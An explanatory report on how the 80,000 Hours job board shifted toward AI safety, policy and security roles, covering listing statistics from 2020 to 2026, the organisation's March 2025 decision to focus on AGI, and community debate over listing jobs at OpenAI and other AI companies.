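# The 80,000 Hours Job Board's Shift Toward AI Roles and Its Focus on AGI

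## The job board and its mix of roles up to early 2025

80,000 Hours is a London-based nonprofit that researches which careers do the most good and gives free career advice. It began in Oxford in October 2011 and, according to the encyclopedia entry *80,000 Hours*, is named after the number of hours in a typical working life. Alongside articles, a podcast and one-to-one advice calls, it runs a job board, which lists vacancies at other organisations that its staff consider promising for people who want to work on large global problems. Roles in AI safety, AI policy and information security (protecting computer systems and data, including AI models, from theft and attack) have made up a growing share of the list. In early 2025, 80,000 Hours went further and decided to focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.

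80,000 Hours grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Until April 2025 its parent was the Effective Ventures Foundation, a charity from the same movement. 80,000 Hours (2025) reports that 59% of respondents to the movement's 2024 survey named it as important in getting them involved, more than named anything else. In notes to its December 2018 review, 80,000 Hours described its aim as filling the most pressing skill gaps in the most pressing problems. It most wanted people to enter AI policy, AI safety research, global priorities research, and operations management at top organisations. The job board listed specific positions for people following this advice.

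According to *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025), an 80,000 Hours newsletter post, the organisation has ranked catastrophic risks from AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. The ranking came years before the growth in AI listings, so it cannot explain the timing of that growth. 80,000 Hours gives the underlying reasoning in the board's FAQ. Most people who will ever live have not yet been born, so a catastrophe that ended or crippled humanity would be an enormous loss. An additional person also usually contributes more to a problem that few people are working on than to one that already has many.

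### How a role gets onto the board

Staff regularly check the vacancy pages of a list of organisations and take tips from experts, colleagues and members of the public. 80,000 Hours' *Open position* (2022), an advert for a new head of the board, says that a curator worked with an outsourced team to gather vacancies from hundreds of sources. Someone reviews each role before it goes on the site. 80,000 Hours says reviewers normally spend less than a minute on a role if they already know the organisation and the type of job. They spend longer on unfamiliar employers and sometimes seek advice from an outside expert. In 2019, the team went through about 20,000 listings and posted about 1,000.

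80,000 Hours may include a role on the board because it lets someone contribute directly to one of the problems on the organisation's list, or because it builds career capital, meaning the skills, knowledge, connections and credentials that help a person have more impact later. Many entry-level and junior roles are there mainly for the career capital, as are those under the board's separate "career development" labels.

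One critic had thought the board was simply a list of high-impact jobs, and hadn't realized that it also included roles for building career capital. In the critic's informal Twitter poll, which received 140 votes, 55% of respondents said that they hadn't known this either and that it mattered. The critic wanted a way to tell the two kinds of listing apart. Staff said they couldn't score impact and career capital separately because every role offers some of both, but they rewrote the FAQ and started changing the tagline. By September 2023 the critic considered the complaint mostly resolved. The distinction still matters when counting roles, because an "AI" listing may be a job that reduces AI risk or a job that could later lead to one.

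80,000 Hours also warns readers not to infer its priorities from the totals. The board labels each role with the problem area or areas it addresses, and the number of roles in an area fluctuates for reasons unrelated to how important staff think the area is. For example, a big charity may advertise dozens of posts while a small research group advertises one. The board also under-represents areas where staff have less expertise, organisations too new for staff to have heard of, very large employers with too many vacancies to sift, and jobs outside the US and UK.

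The warning is fair, but the totals still partly depend on the team's priorities, because staff find more roles in the areas they search more. In 2020 the team put most of its sourcing effort into its priority problems, including AI, and about 20% of its time into everything else, such as global health and factory farming.

A raw count of listings also ignores prominence, because a role at the top of the page counts the same as one far down it. Staff rate the roles, and the board's "Recent Ranked" order scores each one by adding one to its rating and dividing the sum by the number of working days since publication raised to the power 1.8. The "Ranked" order uses a power of 1.1, so a highly rated role sinks more slowly. After ten working days, a role's score has fallen by a factor of about 63 under "Recent Ranked" and about 13 under "Ranked".

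### Roles posted from 2020 to 2024

80,000 Hours publishes the number of vacancies it posted each year and the number of clicks through to employers' adverts. The AI columns below are estimates, calculated by multiplying 80,000 Hours' monthly averages by twelve. There are no such averages for the years before 2023.

| Year | Roles posted | Change on year before | Clicks | AI-related roles (estimate) | AI share |
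|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,820 | – | 146,532 | – | – |
| 2021 | 3,212 | +76% | 221,906 | – | – |
| 2022 | 4,317 | +34% | 431,602 | – | – |
| 2023 | 5,210 | +21% | 781,381 | 756 | 15% |
| 2024 | 5,498 | +6% | 961,519 | 1,260 | 23% |

The board tripled in four years, but by 2024 it had nearly stopped growing. Staff still posted 67% more AI-related roles in 2024 than in 2023, an average of 105 a month, up from 63. That added about 500 AI roles over the year. The number of other postings seems to have been roughly flat, falling about 5%, from about 4,450 to about 4,240. AI roles therefore accounted for more than all of the board's net growth in the year before the change of strategy.

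The annual averages don't fully show when AI postings increased. Postings climbed through 2023, levelled off in 2024, and reached a new monthly record in January 2025.

80,000 Hours may not have counted "AI-related" roles in the same way as the yearly totals, and it concedes that its judgements about what to include and how to categorise it are surely wrong in places. A different definition could move the 15% or 23% share by several percentage points, though the direction of the change is more certain. The team also says it got better at adding jobs over the years, which would inflate any raw count, but a general improvement should have lifted the other areas too, and they shrank slightly. Either there were more suitable AI vacancies or staff had got better at finding AI vacancies in particular, and probably both were true.

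A well-documented case of sourcing effort changing the number of listings comes from biosecurity. *An Analysis of Engineering Jobs on the 80,000 Hours Job Board*, from the group High Impact Engineers, tracks listings for physical (as opposed to software) engineers between October 2022 and February 2024. The board listed fewer than five of these jobs a month until July 2023 and around ten a month afterwards, while the overall flow of new roles stayed steady. The data came from saved email alerts, some of which may be missing, but 80,000 Hours gave the most likely explanation for the increase, which is that its staff searched for technical biosecurity roles in June and July 2023. Every engineering alert from those two months was for such a role, and half of all the engineering jobs over the full period were in biosecurity.

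Within AI, 80,000 Hours found that listings calling for policy skills rose after mid-2023 and stayed high. It noted that this coincided with its decision to put AI governance and policy at the top of its ranking of career paths. Governments were hiring more people to work on AI at around that time, which may explain both the ranking and the listings. The new ranking may also have led staff to look for policy jobs, but the published figures aren't enough to separate the two effects.

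Research was the most commonly requested skill in AI listings, and outreach was among the least. (A later analysis, *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, also examines skills, covering March 2023 to March 2026.) Nonprofits posted the most AI roles, except briefly in early 2024, when companies and governments each posted more. 80,000 Hours suspects this is partly because it is a nonprofit that works closely with other nonprofits and can assess their jobs more easily.

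Most of the AI listings were for junior roles (one to four years of experience) and mid-career roles (five to nine years), which also grew the most. Senior and entry-level roles were scarcer. The listings may understate demand for senior people, because the board carries only public adverts and employers may not advertise such jobs publicly. Employers often told 80,000 Hours that they would love to hire someone with decades of experience.

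### The board on one day in June 2024

The yearly figures don't break down the rest of the board. The most useful record of it is an archived copy of the 80,000 Hours job board that the web-scanning service urlscan.io captured on 27 June. The capture date doesn't include a year, but it is almost certainly 2024, because the newest listings include internships for spring 2025 and the footer still lists 80,000 Hours as an Effective Ventures project, which it stopped being in April 2025. The board had 897 open roles that day.

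| Label | Open roles | Share of 897 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety & policy | 264 | 29% |
| Global health & development | 202 | 23% |
| Career development: policy & government | 133 | 15% |
| Biosecurity & pandemic preparedness | 90 | 10% |
| Career development: technical | 62 | 7% |
| Climate change | 61 | 7% |
| Animal welfare | 54 | 6% |
| Nuclear security | 25 | 3% |
| Global priorities research (later "macrostrategy") | 24 | 3% |
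| Building effective altruism | 22 | 2% |

AI was the largest single area but far from a majority. Global health, climate and animal welfare together had 317 labels, against AI's 264. A role can carry several labels, but there were only 40 more labels (937) than roles. So if every role had at least one label, those three areas covered at least 277 separate roles, still more than AI.

This table omits information security because the board treats it as a skill. Of the 86 roles with that label, many were presumably also labeled AI, but at least one, a cybersecurity post at the European Union's Joint Research Centre, was labeled policy and not AI. Together, AI and information security made up between 29% and 39% of the board, depending on the overlap.

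The experience tags overlap much more, since many jobs suit people at more than one stage. Mid-career was the most common, on 520 roles, followed by junior on 461, senior on 325 and entry-level on 298. The archived page gives these totals only for the whole board, not by problem area.

AI's 29% share of roles open on the day of the capture is higher than its 23% share of roles posted during 2024, but the two figures needn't conflict, because AI listings may have stayed up longer. The number of open roles is roughly the number posted per day multiplied by the average number of days a listing stays up, so at 2024's rate of about 15 new roles a day, 897 open roles imply an average stay of about 60 days. Average stays of about 77 days for AI listings and 55 days for the rest would account for the gap, though nobody has published the actual durations. AI postings may also have been above their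 yearly average in the weeks before the capture, or the "AI safety & policy" label may cover a slightly different set of jobs from the "AI-related" count.

Older figures for open roles aren't broken down by area. An early redesign increased the number of vacancies on the board from about 20 to more than 100, according to the undated update *List of 80,000 Hours content from the last 4 months*. By February 2019 the board had 235, 104 of them new that month, according to 80,000 Hours' *Find your highest impact role* (2019). High Impact Engineers found between 680 and 880 open roles from May 2022 to February 2024, so in June 2024 the board was about as large as it had ever been.

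The 2019 update highlights 15 vacancies. They include jobs at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an AI safety group), OpenAI and DeepMind, two roles in global poverty and health, two in farm animal welfare, and several in foreign and security policy. These vacancies were hand-picked, so they don't show each field's share of the board, but they suggest that it had a broad mix of roles from early on.

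### What counted as an AI role at OpenAI and Anthropic

Some of the AI listings were for jobs at companies building the most advanced, or "frontier", AI systems. The June 2024 copy of the board listed 39 open roles at Anthropic and 16 at OpenAI. Their combined total of 55 equalled that of the US government, the employer with the most listings.

For years staff took a broad view of which jobs at such companies belonged on the board, which greatly widened its AI category. The 2019 highlights from 80,000 Hours included a recruiter and events specialist at OpenAI and a software engineer at DeepMind. In May 2023 a critic wrote to staff about listings that seemed to have little to do with safety, such as an IT support engineer at OpenAI and a technical product manager at Anthropic. Staff removed one OpenAI software job, which on a second look seemed closer to making the models more capable. They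 kept most of the others, again on career-capital grounds, arguing that working at a leading AI company, even outside its safety teams, could be the best career step for some readers.

The argument peaked in mid-2024, after a wave of safety researchers had left OpenAI and the press had reported that the company threatened departing employees' equity to keep them from criticising it. Another critic publicly called on 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from the board. The critic argued that OpenAI had been manipulative and reckless and had failed to put serious work into preventing catastrophe, so a community worried about AI risk should stop sending it talent for free. The critic allowed that a few people might do good there, but said they would need a strong will and a clear plan for working in a hostile environment, and that a job board was a poor way to find them.

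Conor Barnes, who ran the board, agreed with much of the criticism. He replied that he too had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety, and that since the news broke the board had posted only the company's information security and direct safety roles, a small share of the jobs OpenAI advertised. He wanted to keep listing those roles because he thought that protecting even a reckless developer's models from theft was useful, and that a safety researcher there might do something important despite having little political power inside the company. He also did not consider a listing an endorsement of the employer. The board's FAQ likewise says that 80,000 Hours endorses the role and not the organisation, and that it would not recommend a job that directly causes a lot of harm, even for the sake of some greater good.

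Critics asked Barnes how 80,000 Hours could know that a job with "alignment" in its description was really about preventing catastrophe. Barnes said he judged by the stated work of the team, and that he already left out some OpenAI roles with a safety label because he doubted them. The critics thought this meant trusting a company with a record of misleading people. They also questioned whether the listings were needed, since anyone capable of doing good inside OpenAI would already know it was hiring. They argued that the main effect of a listing might be to lend OpenAI some of 80,000 Hours' credibility. Defenders answered that OpenAI would fill the jobs anyway, and that it was better for them to go to people who cared about safety.

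Much of this debate depended on how ordinary visitors interpret a listing, which no one involved knew. One participant thought the board should split into two sections, but said they would move towards the existing approach if a survey found that fewer than 10% of visitors took a listing as a kind of endorsement. No one in the exchange produced such a survey. 80,000 Hours kept the narrower set of OpenAI roles and revised its notes on listings at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The notes link to its article on the pros and cons of working at an AI company.

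The tighter rule makes the 2024 count harder to interpret. In March 2025, 80,000 Hours reported fewer safety-relevant postings at OpenAI over the previous year and more at Google DeepMind. Some of the fall at OpenAI may reflect what the company was advertising, and some probably reflects the board's own filter. AI's share of the board rose that year even though staff had become stricter about OpenAI, one of the best-known employers in the field.

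## The March 2025 decision to focus on AGI

AI listings were already driving the job board's growth when 80,000 Hours changed its strategy. On 20 March 2025, it announced on the Effective Altruism Forum that it would focus on helping people work on a safe transition to a world with AGI. Its chief executive, Niel Bowerman, explained the reasons in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025).

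80,000 Hours thought AI companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. Laws and norms for AGI weren't yet in place, so people who got involved early could help shape them. Fairly little work had gone into reducing the risks, and 80,000 Hours could bring more people into it. Bowerman concluded that most of the best ways to have an impact with one's career now involved helping the transition to AGI go well, though he didn't think everyone should work on AI. He called the decision a bet that might fail.

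Bowerman supported the 2030 date with the views of AI company insiders, an analysis of the limits to AI's growth by the research group Epoch, a review of the arguments on both sides by a researcher about to join 80,000 Hours, and a forecast on the prediction website Metaculus. One commenter objected strongly to the Metaculus forecast. An AI system could meet the forecast's definition of AGI by passing a few tests, such as exams in coding and general knowledge and the assembly of a complicated model car. It wouldn't have to work on anything for days or weeks, or learn new tasks as fast as a person.

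Bowerman agreed that the question was a "mediocre proxy" and said he had included it mainly to show how much expectations had changed. His colleague Cody Fenwick said the forecast had moved from about 2056 to 2058 in March 2022 to 2030 three years later. Internally, 80,000 Hours used a stricter definition from Google DeepMind, under which AGI performs at least as well as half of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The forecast is therefore better evidence of changing expectations than of when AGI in this stricter sense would arrive.

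*We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, the version of the announcement on the 80,000 Hours website, referred to "AGI by 2030" through January 2026 and now refers to AGI "within the next decade", according to a footnote. Staff still consider 2030 plausible, but they think AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, and give neither period a probability above one half. This somewhat weakens the case for hurrying, although a decade is still short compared with a career.

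80,000 Hours had long ranked AI first while covering many other problems, and the case for working on AI doesn't by itself show that it should do less about the others. Its main argument for narrowing was that it had too few writers and researchers to cover AI safety well, and wanted to do that before anything else. Staff also felt that the website misrepresented their views. Arden Koehler, who ran the site, said that it promised readers the key information for a high-impact career but didn't convey that AGI might be close.

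Staff would choose what to work on by asking how much it would help AI go better, rather than how closely it related to AI. Biosecurity could pass this test because AI may increase the risk of pandemics, but global health mostly could not. Fenwick thought that even halving malaria deaths within a year wouldn't meaningfully improve the chances of a good outcome from AGI, though he considered the work valuable for the lives it saves. Work could also pass the test by helping indirectly. For example, 80,000 Hours went ahead with a book version of its general career guide partly because it expected the book to bring in more readers.

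### What would change in each programme

The effect on each programme depended on how much it already focused on AI. On 4 April, after questions from readers, Bowerman published tentative plans for the coming months. The table combines these plans with the original announcement.

| Programme | Before the change | Plan in spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New articles | A range of problems | Almost none on topics unrelated to AGI |
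| Existing articles | A range of problems | Stay online, with non-AI topics less prominent |
| Podcast | About 40% of main episodes on AI over two years | About 80% on AI |
| One-to-one advice | Priority to people interested in the top problems, especially AI | Little change, but a higher bar for applicants not mainly interested in AI |
| Headhunting | Focused on AI | No change |
| Video | New programme | Mostly topics relevant to AGI |
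| Job board | A range of problems | Non-AI roles continue under a higher bar, probably in smaller numbers |

The decision would change the articles much more than the job board. 80,000 Hours explained that adding a non-AGI job takes little away from the search for AGI jobs, whereas writing a non-AGI article means not writing one about AGI.

That explanation works best for jobs that are easy to find and assess. Searching for new vacancies and vetting unfamiliar employers take longer. On 21 March, Conor Barnes said in two comments on Bowerman's post that he planned to shift much of that work to AI safety.

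Barnes said the higher bar would mostly affect how much effort his team put into finding roles in global health, animal welfare and climate change. The team would spend less time looking for new vacancies and judging borderline ones. He was still happy to list jobs that were easy to identify as promising, and said global health and animal welfare were lucky to have outside help in identifying them from groups such as GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people found charities.

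Barnes named no equivalent for climate change. Bowerman's April plan was to move climate, global health and animal welfare roles to "more automated curation" so that staff could spend more time on AI and related areas. He expected to rely more on evaluators such as GiveWell, and warned that coverage might get worse in areas without good evaluators.

"Raising the bar" covered both a stricter standard for accepting roles, which Bowerman described in April as only slightly higher, and less searching for roles, which could reduce the number of listings even if the standard stayed the same. 80,000 Hours didn't publish a threshold or target number for either, so a later fall in global health listings, for example, wouldn't be enough to tell which change had caused it.

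Barnes kept biosecurity, nuclear security and jobs building the effective altruism movement in scope under the new strategy, because he thought they would all be important if AGI was close. The board also planned to give more prominence to the roles it thought, from conversations with experts, were likely to have the most impact, a change that wouldn't show up in a count of listings.

A reader asked Barnes whether there was now room for another board that treated all causes equally. Barnes said he wouldn't describe the 80,000 Hours board as doing that even then, and that others now had room to expand. But he wasn't sure a new general board would be the best use of anyone's effort, because three existing boards already divided the field between them. Very roughly, 80,000 Hours would focus on existential risks (threats of human extinction or permanent collapse), the career-advice nonprofit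 Probably Good would lean towards global health, and Animal Advocacy Careers would cover animal welfare. The reader replied that this would work only if enough people knew about the other two boards, and suggested that 80,000 Hours link to them. Barnes didn't list climate change as a focus of any of the three.

### Objections and replies

Many commenters welcomed the decision, including people in AI safety who had worried that the movement's larger organisations would react too slowly. But the two comments with the most votes were critical. Staff replied at length to most of the objections, though they said little about consultation and didn't take up the proposal for a public commitment to reverse course.

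The top-voted comment came from someone who was excited about the new direction but sad to lose the old 80,000 Hours as a trusted general adviser. The commenter argued that smaller projects couldn't quickly replace the advice, search rankings and reputation it had built over thirteen years. The commenter added that even if AGI was five years away, the world would still need nuclear and biosecurity specialists doing their best work, whether or not those specialists believed the forecast.

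Fenwick agreed about the specialists and said their work was within the new strategy. He thought the loss was smaller than the commenter feared, because the old articles and career guide would stay online and 80,000 Hours had openly put AI first for years. His reply addressed the concern about existing advice better than the concern about future advice, since 80,000 Hours had said it would do little or no research into careers in areas unrelated to AI.

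The second most popular comment, from someone who worked on AI full-time, questioned whether a central organisation should commit so heavily to one cause. The commenter argued that putting existential risk first depends on weighting the long-term future heavily, and possibly on letting tiny chances of enormous benefits outweigh everything else. Koehler replied that the risks from AGI were high enough to come first without such reasoning, though some concern for future people might be necessary. The commenter found this reasonable and disagreed "but not strongly", but still thought the doubt was a reason for a general organisation to stay broader.

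Two other participants focused on who else could do the work. One argued that the movement needed an adviser covering all causes, and that 80,000 Hours was the obvious candidate. The other said the same argument applied to AI, because the movement urgently needed a strong AI careers organisation and 80,000 Hours could become one faster than anybody else. Their disagreement therefore depended on which of the two gaps would do more harm over the next few years, and which would be easier for another group to fill.

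80,000 Hours named Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers as alternatives, but it didn't show that they could meet the demand. Zachary Robinson, chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, wanted general career resources to exist but said that his organisation wasn't the right place for them at the time. He hoped that Probably Good, which had just announced that it was restarting one-to-one advice, would take on much of the work. He also suggested that the EA Opportunity Board, which his organisation had recently started running, could list a wider range of jobs.

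**A separate AI brand.** Several people suggested that 80,000 Hours keep its name for general advice and launch the AI work under another name. Koehler said that staff were still considering a second website but not a new organisation, because creating one would take a lot of work and they felt the change was urgent. A new site would also have to build an audience from nothing. More fundamentally, Koehler thought that an organisation willing to follow the evidence to any cause should tell its existing audience which cause it now considered most pressing.

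Another commenter asked whether someone else could take over the non-AI work. Fenwick said that staff had considered this, but that 80,000 Hours had no separate part working on other causes that could be split off. The idea of a second site remained open. One supporter of the decision added that a shared purpose would make it easier to hire AI specialists, and preferred the decision to most senior staff leaving to start something new. Another participant saw a case for changing the name or branding after all, so that nobody would assume 80,000 Hours was still covering careers in global health.

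People often come to effective altruism through causes such as global health and become interested in AI later. Because 80,000 Hours had helped bring so many people into the movement, critics feared that a narrower message would turn many newcomers away. A French translator of the career guide said they had found the movement through the site and later came to prioritise existential risk, but would probably have skipped a site about AI. A group organiser at the University of Chicago expected to stop sending students from the group's introductory course to 80,000 Hours for advice.

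Staff largely conceded the point. Chana Messinger, a recent hire, called it "definitely a hit" but worth it overall. Koehler thought the audience might shrink, but hoped a more urgent message would attract other people, especially older ones. She said a smaller audience could still do more good if more of its members moved into the most important work. Bowerman's April plan still sent new visitors to the general career guide first, which should soften the effect. The translator warned that a narrow focus on AI could cut the supply of effective do-gooders by 13.5%. Staff gave no estimate of how many people the change would attract or put off.

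Some commenters thought the new openness would help newcomers. The Chicago organisers had already felt uncomfortable presenting 80,000 Hours as a source of advice on every cause, because they knew how much it favoured AI. An AI safety researcher argued that advisers with strong views should state them rather than look neutral. Another participant replied that advisers can hold strong views and still help people pursue their own goals, as therapists do, so being honest about a narrower approach doesn't settle whether the approach is right.

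An AI safety researcher praised 80,000 Hours for announcing the change openly but found it odd that a small group of staff had made a decision likely to alter the whole movement. The researcher didn't ask for a vote but thought other people's views should have counted, and asked whether the organisation now aimed to help people do good according to their own views or the organisation's. No staff member answered in the thread. Another commenter would have liked more notice.

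The closest thing to a reply was Messinger's remark in another exchange that 80,000 Hours had been talking about the issue for more than a year. Fenwick said that one reason for publishing the strategy was to let others judge it and coordinate their own plans, but by then 80,000 Hours had already decided. Staff responded much more fully to complaints about the announcement's tone. Bowerman apologised to a reader who felt the announcement ignored the people it would hurt, and Koehler, who had reviewed the text, wished it had shown more awareness of the downsides.

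One reader asked what would happen if AI became impressive but never transformed the world, and suggested that 80,000 Hours could lose credibility for years. Koehler accepted the risk, writing that slow progress would probably be "worse for our impact, but better for the world", and that the organisation would tell people that careers depending on early AGI were a gamble. Another commenter noted that 80,000 Hours would gain credibility if it turned out to be right. Koehler's reply clearly explained why staff would accept a loss of reputation, but offered little to protect the parts of the organisation that didn't depend on AI.

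A few critics argued that there was no safe way to build AGI and that 80,000 Hours should go further and campaign to stop it altogether. One of them said that sending idealistic young people to AI companies had mainly helped those companies look responsible. Bowerman and Koehler replied that they were less pessimistic about AGI and doubted that a worldwide halt was achievable. Koehler added that working out how a pause could succeed would fit the new strategy. Neither responded directly to the criticism about AI companies, which is relevant to the job board because it lists jobs at them.

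80,000 Hours said from the start that it planned to identify signs that the strategy was failing, such as new information about AI's likely path or about its own ability to help. It set a "reasonably high threshold" for changing its overall approach and promised to revisit its goals after 2025. Five days after the announcement, a commenter asked when it would choose these signs, whether it would publish them and how likely it thought the decision was to be wrong. Another proposed that 80,000 Hours promise to return to its broader work if AI investment fell below a stated amount or if AI systems failed to reach a stated benchmark by 2030. This commenter thought the promise would reassure people working on other causes that the change wasn't permanent.

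Staff did not reply to either in the thread. Without stated conditions, outsiders found it hard to tell what evidence would change the strategy. When 80,000 Hours later revised its AGI forecast, it reworded the announcement and kept the focus on AI.

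## How the listings changed from spring 2025 to mid-2026

The first changes to the job board after the March 2025 decision were mostly to how it displayed roles. In its September 2025 review, 80,000 Hours reported that Conor Barnes had added tags to highlight some roles and was testing ways to sort the list by relevance as well as date. He had also changed the page of recommended organisations, which had shown the top ones in each problem area, to focus on those with promising jobs for helping AGI go well, including some in biosecurity. A separate page collected courses, fellowships and internships that build career capital.

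Barnes kept adding roles in global health, climate change and animal welfare but, as he had planned in the spring, spent somewhat less time on them and relied more on outside evaluators. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that it might miss less established organisations as a result. Evaluators usually need a track record to judge, so they may not yet have recommended a charity that is doing excellent work in its first year. Large, well-known charities would still appear, so the number of global health listings could stay steady while the range of employers narrowed.

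A comparison of the board's two ranking formulas, which 80,000 Hours gives in its FAQ, shows how much the sort order matters. Suppose that one role has a rating of 9 and went up five working days ago, while another has a rating of 1 and went up two working days ago. (These ratings are invented for the example.)

| Sort order | Formula | Rating 9, five days old | Rating 1, two days old |
|---|---|---|---|
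| Recent Ranked | (rating + 1) / workdays^1.8 × 1000 | 552 | 574 |
| Ranked | (rating + 1) / workdays^1.1 × 1000 | 1,703 | 933 |

"Recent Ranked" puts the newer role slightly ahead despite its much lower rating, while "Ranked" puts the older role well ahead. Staff could therefore move AI jobs up the page without adding or removing vacancies, either by giving those jobs higher ratings or by steering visitors towards "Ranked".

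A higher rating only delays a role's fall down the listings. Raising a role's rating from 4 to 9 doubles its score, but under "Recent Ranked" the role drops after just over seven working days to the score it would have had after five with the lower rating. Under "Ranked", this takes just over nine working days. Ratings matter even less in the board's "New" order, where they only affect the order of roles published on the same day.

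The sorting trials don't seem to have changed the formulas. According to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*, which covers the second half of 2025, staff tested alternatives in the last quarter and found that the existing algorithm performed best. They didn't say how they measured performance, which matters because an algorithm that gets the most clicks won't necessarily send the most people to the jobs that staff consider most valuable.

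In the same quarter, the team launched a trial user portal, which recommends jobs to each person and tracks their applications. If many people come to rely on it, the order of the public list will matter less, and outsiders will find it harder to see which jobs 80,000 Hours is promoting. The team also missed its target for clicks through to job adverts, which it put down to time spent on the portal. Visits to the main 80,000 Hours website also fell after marketing cuts, so the missed target is weak evidence about what visitors thought of the new mix of jobs.

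According to 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), about 88% of users who had clicked on roles since the March 2025 decision had clicked only or mostly on those relevant to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. This figure partly reflects 80,000 Hours' own choices, because the board was by then giving such roles more prominence and the marketing team was trying to attract people already interested in AI.

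### How many roles the board posted

Barnes gave data on 3,654 postings in AI safety and security to a fellow studying recruitment in the field. The postings run from 13 March 2023 to 9 March 2026, but the published analysis doesn't split them by year. Subtracting the totals implied by the monthly averages that 80,000 Hours reported for 2023 and 2024 gives a rough rate from 2025 on.

A reasonable estimate is that the board posted 120 AI roles a month in the 14.3 months from the start of January 2025. At 63 a month, it would have posted about 605 AI roles between 13 March and the end of 2023, and at 105 a month, 1,260 in 2024. That leaves about 1,790 for the period from January 2025, or 125 a month. This is probably too high, because postings rose during 2023 and the later months of that year probably had more than 63 each. But even if all of the roughly 756 AI roles from 2023 had gone up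 after 13 March, the rate since January 2025 would still be about 115 a month.

The estimate also assumes that "AI safety and security" in the dataset covers the same jobs as "AI-related" in the averages. If the dataset's definition were 10% narrower, the rate since January 2025 would be about 138 a month, and if it were 10% wider, the rate would be about 112.

AI postings averaged 120 a month, about 14% above their 2024 average, after growing 67% the year before. So the decision to focus on AGI doesn't seem to have caused a surge in AI listings. Perhaps staff were already finding most of the suitable vacancies, or employers weren't creating them much faster. The period includes the 11 weeks before the announcement, so the estimate can't isolate the effect of the new strategy.

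The total number of roles is even less certain. In September 2025, 80,000 Hours said the board listed about 5,000 roles a year, compared with 5,498 in 2024. Around May 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Our top tips for becoming a better applicant* gave the figure as "over three thousand new jobs each year". The September figure may be rounded from earlier years, and the later one may be a cautious minimum.

If the board posted 5,000 roles in 2025 and 120 a month were in AI, postings outside AI fell by about a sixth from 2024. If it posted only slightly more than 3,000, they fell by more than half. Because the total is so uncertain, any figure for AI's share of postings in 2025 would be a guess.

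A better count exists for biosecurity, which Barnes had kept within the new strategy. In a forum comment, Barnes broke down the biosecurity roles posted in 2025 by experience level, and these add up to 287.

| Experience tag | Biosecurity roles posted in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Entry-level | 32 |
| Entry-level and junior | 12 |
| Junior | 69 |
| Junior and mid-career | 31 |
| Mid-career | 73 |
| Mid-career and senior | 20 |
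| Senior | 40 |
| Multiple levels | 10 |

Barnes wrote the comment before mid-February 2026, possibly before the end of 2025, so the tally may not cover all of 2025. There is no matching count for 2024, so the tally can't show whether biosecurity postings rose or fell.

Barnes was answering a student who had argued that biosecurity mostly hires people with long experience. By his count, half of the roles (144) were tagged as suitable for people with less than five years' experience, even leaving out the ten tagged with multiple levels. The student replied that many supposedly junior jobs required a master's degree or a PhD, or were also open to senior applicants. Another commenter asked who got the jobs, since in a competitive field an employer might hire someone much more experienced than the advert required. The tags don't show who was hired, but they do show that the board had plenty of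 biosecurity jobs aimed at people early in their careers.

### Information security and jobs at AI companies

Research was the most common skill employers wanted, appearing on 43% of the 3,654 AI postings. Jobs at AI companies looked quite different from the rest. The analysis counted 645 postings at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. The last column below comes from subtracting those postings from the full dataset.

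| Skill | All 3,654 postings | 645 at AI companies | Other 3,009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 43% | 37.1% | 44.3% |
| Policy | 24.4% | 14.0% | 26.6% |
| Software engineering | 20.7% | 39.2% | 16.8% |
| Information security | 18.7% | 48.7% | 12.3% |

A posting can carry more than one of these tags. The six companies accounted for about 18% of all postings but 46% of those tagged information security. Anthropic had 253 of the 645 postings, but it wasn't responsible for the pattern, since its own share of security jobs was slightly lower, at 45.5%.

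AI companies have good reason to hire security staff, but the board's own rules also raise the percentage. In a forum exchange after the March 2025 decision, Barnes said the board's policy was not to list jobs that make the leading companies' AI more capable, and excluding those jobs makes security a larger share of the rest. The 48.7% therefore describes only the jobs that 80,000 Hours accepted, and the companies' overall hiring could look very different.

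Barnes also said he wouldn't list a job he thought was harmful overall in the hope that a reader would do less damage in it than someone else, or a job that a person had to do badly in order to do good. He might list a job in which the average recruit would make the world worse but a typical user of the board would make it better, although he couldn't immediately think of an example.

A critic replied that Barnes was assuming people could control AI far more capable than themselves. If they can't, the critic argued, safety work at AI companies creates a false sense of security and encourages the companies to keep building. This objection applies less directly to many of the information security jobs, because preventing the theft of a dangerous model could be useful whether or not anyone knows how to control it. It would still count against those jobs if better security mainly helped the companies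 expand.

The dataset is less reliable for comparing types of employer. The analysis counted only 440 nonprofit postings, fewer than it counted at the six AI companies, although 80,000 Hours had found nonprofits to be the main source of AI roles. This is probably because the analysis classed only 53 of the 540 organisations in the data as nonprofits, using a list chosen partly by hand. More than half of all postings fell outside its four categories of AI companies, nonprofits, public institutions and universities.

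A single employer can also dominate a category. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, posted 215 of the 386 jobs at public institutions. A third of its jobs were tagged as software engineering, compared with about 12% of jobs at other public institutions.

Senior jobs called for a different mix of skills. Among 349 postings with titles such as "director" or "head", more than half had the management tag and only 8.6% had the research tag. Some jobs may appear more than once, and some adverts may have led to several hires, so these figures aren't counts of people hired. About two of the dataset's three years came before the March 2025 decision, so the percentages can't show whether the board's preferred skills changed afterwards.

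### What employers and applicants reported

In September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who had found opportunities through the job board during 2024 and another 40 so far in 2025. It thought the true number could be up to three times as high, because people often report a new job late or not at all.

According to 80,000 Hours' next update, it then surveyed 91 organisations and learned of about 181 more placements. Some of these may date from earlier years, so the survey doesn't show that placements rose from 142 to 181. The placement records also include fellowships, scholarships, contract work and volunteer positions.

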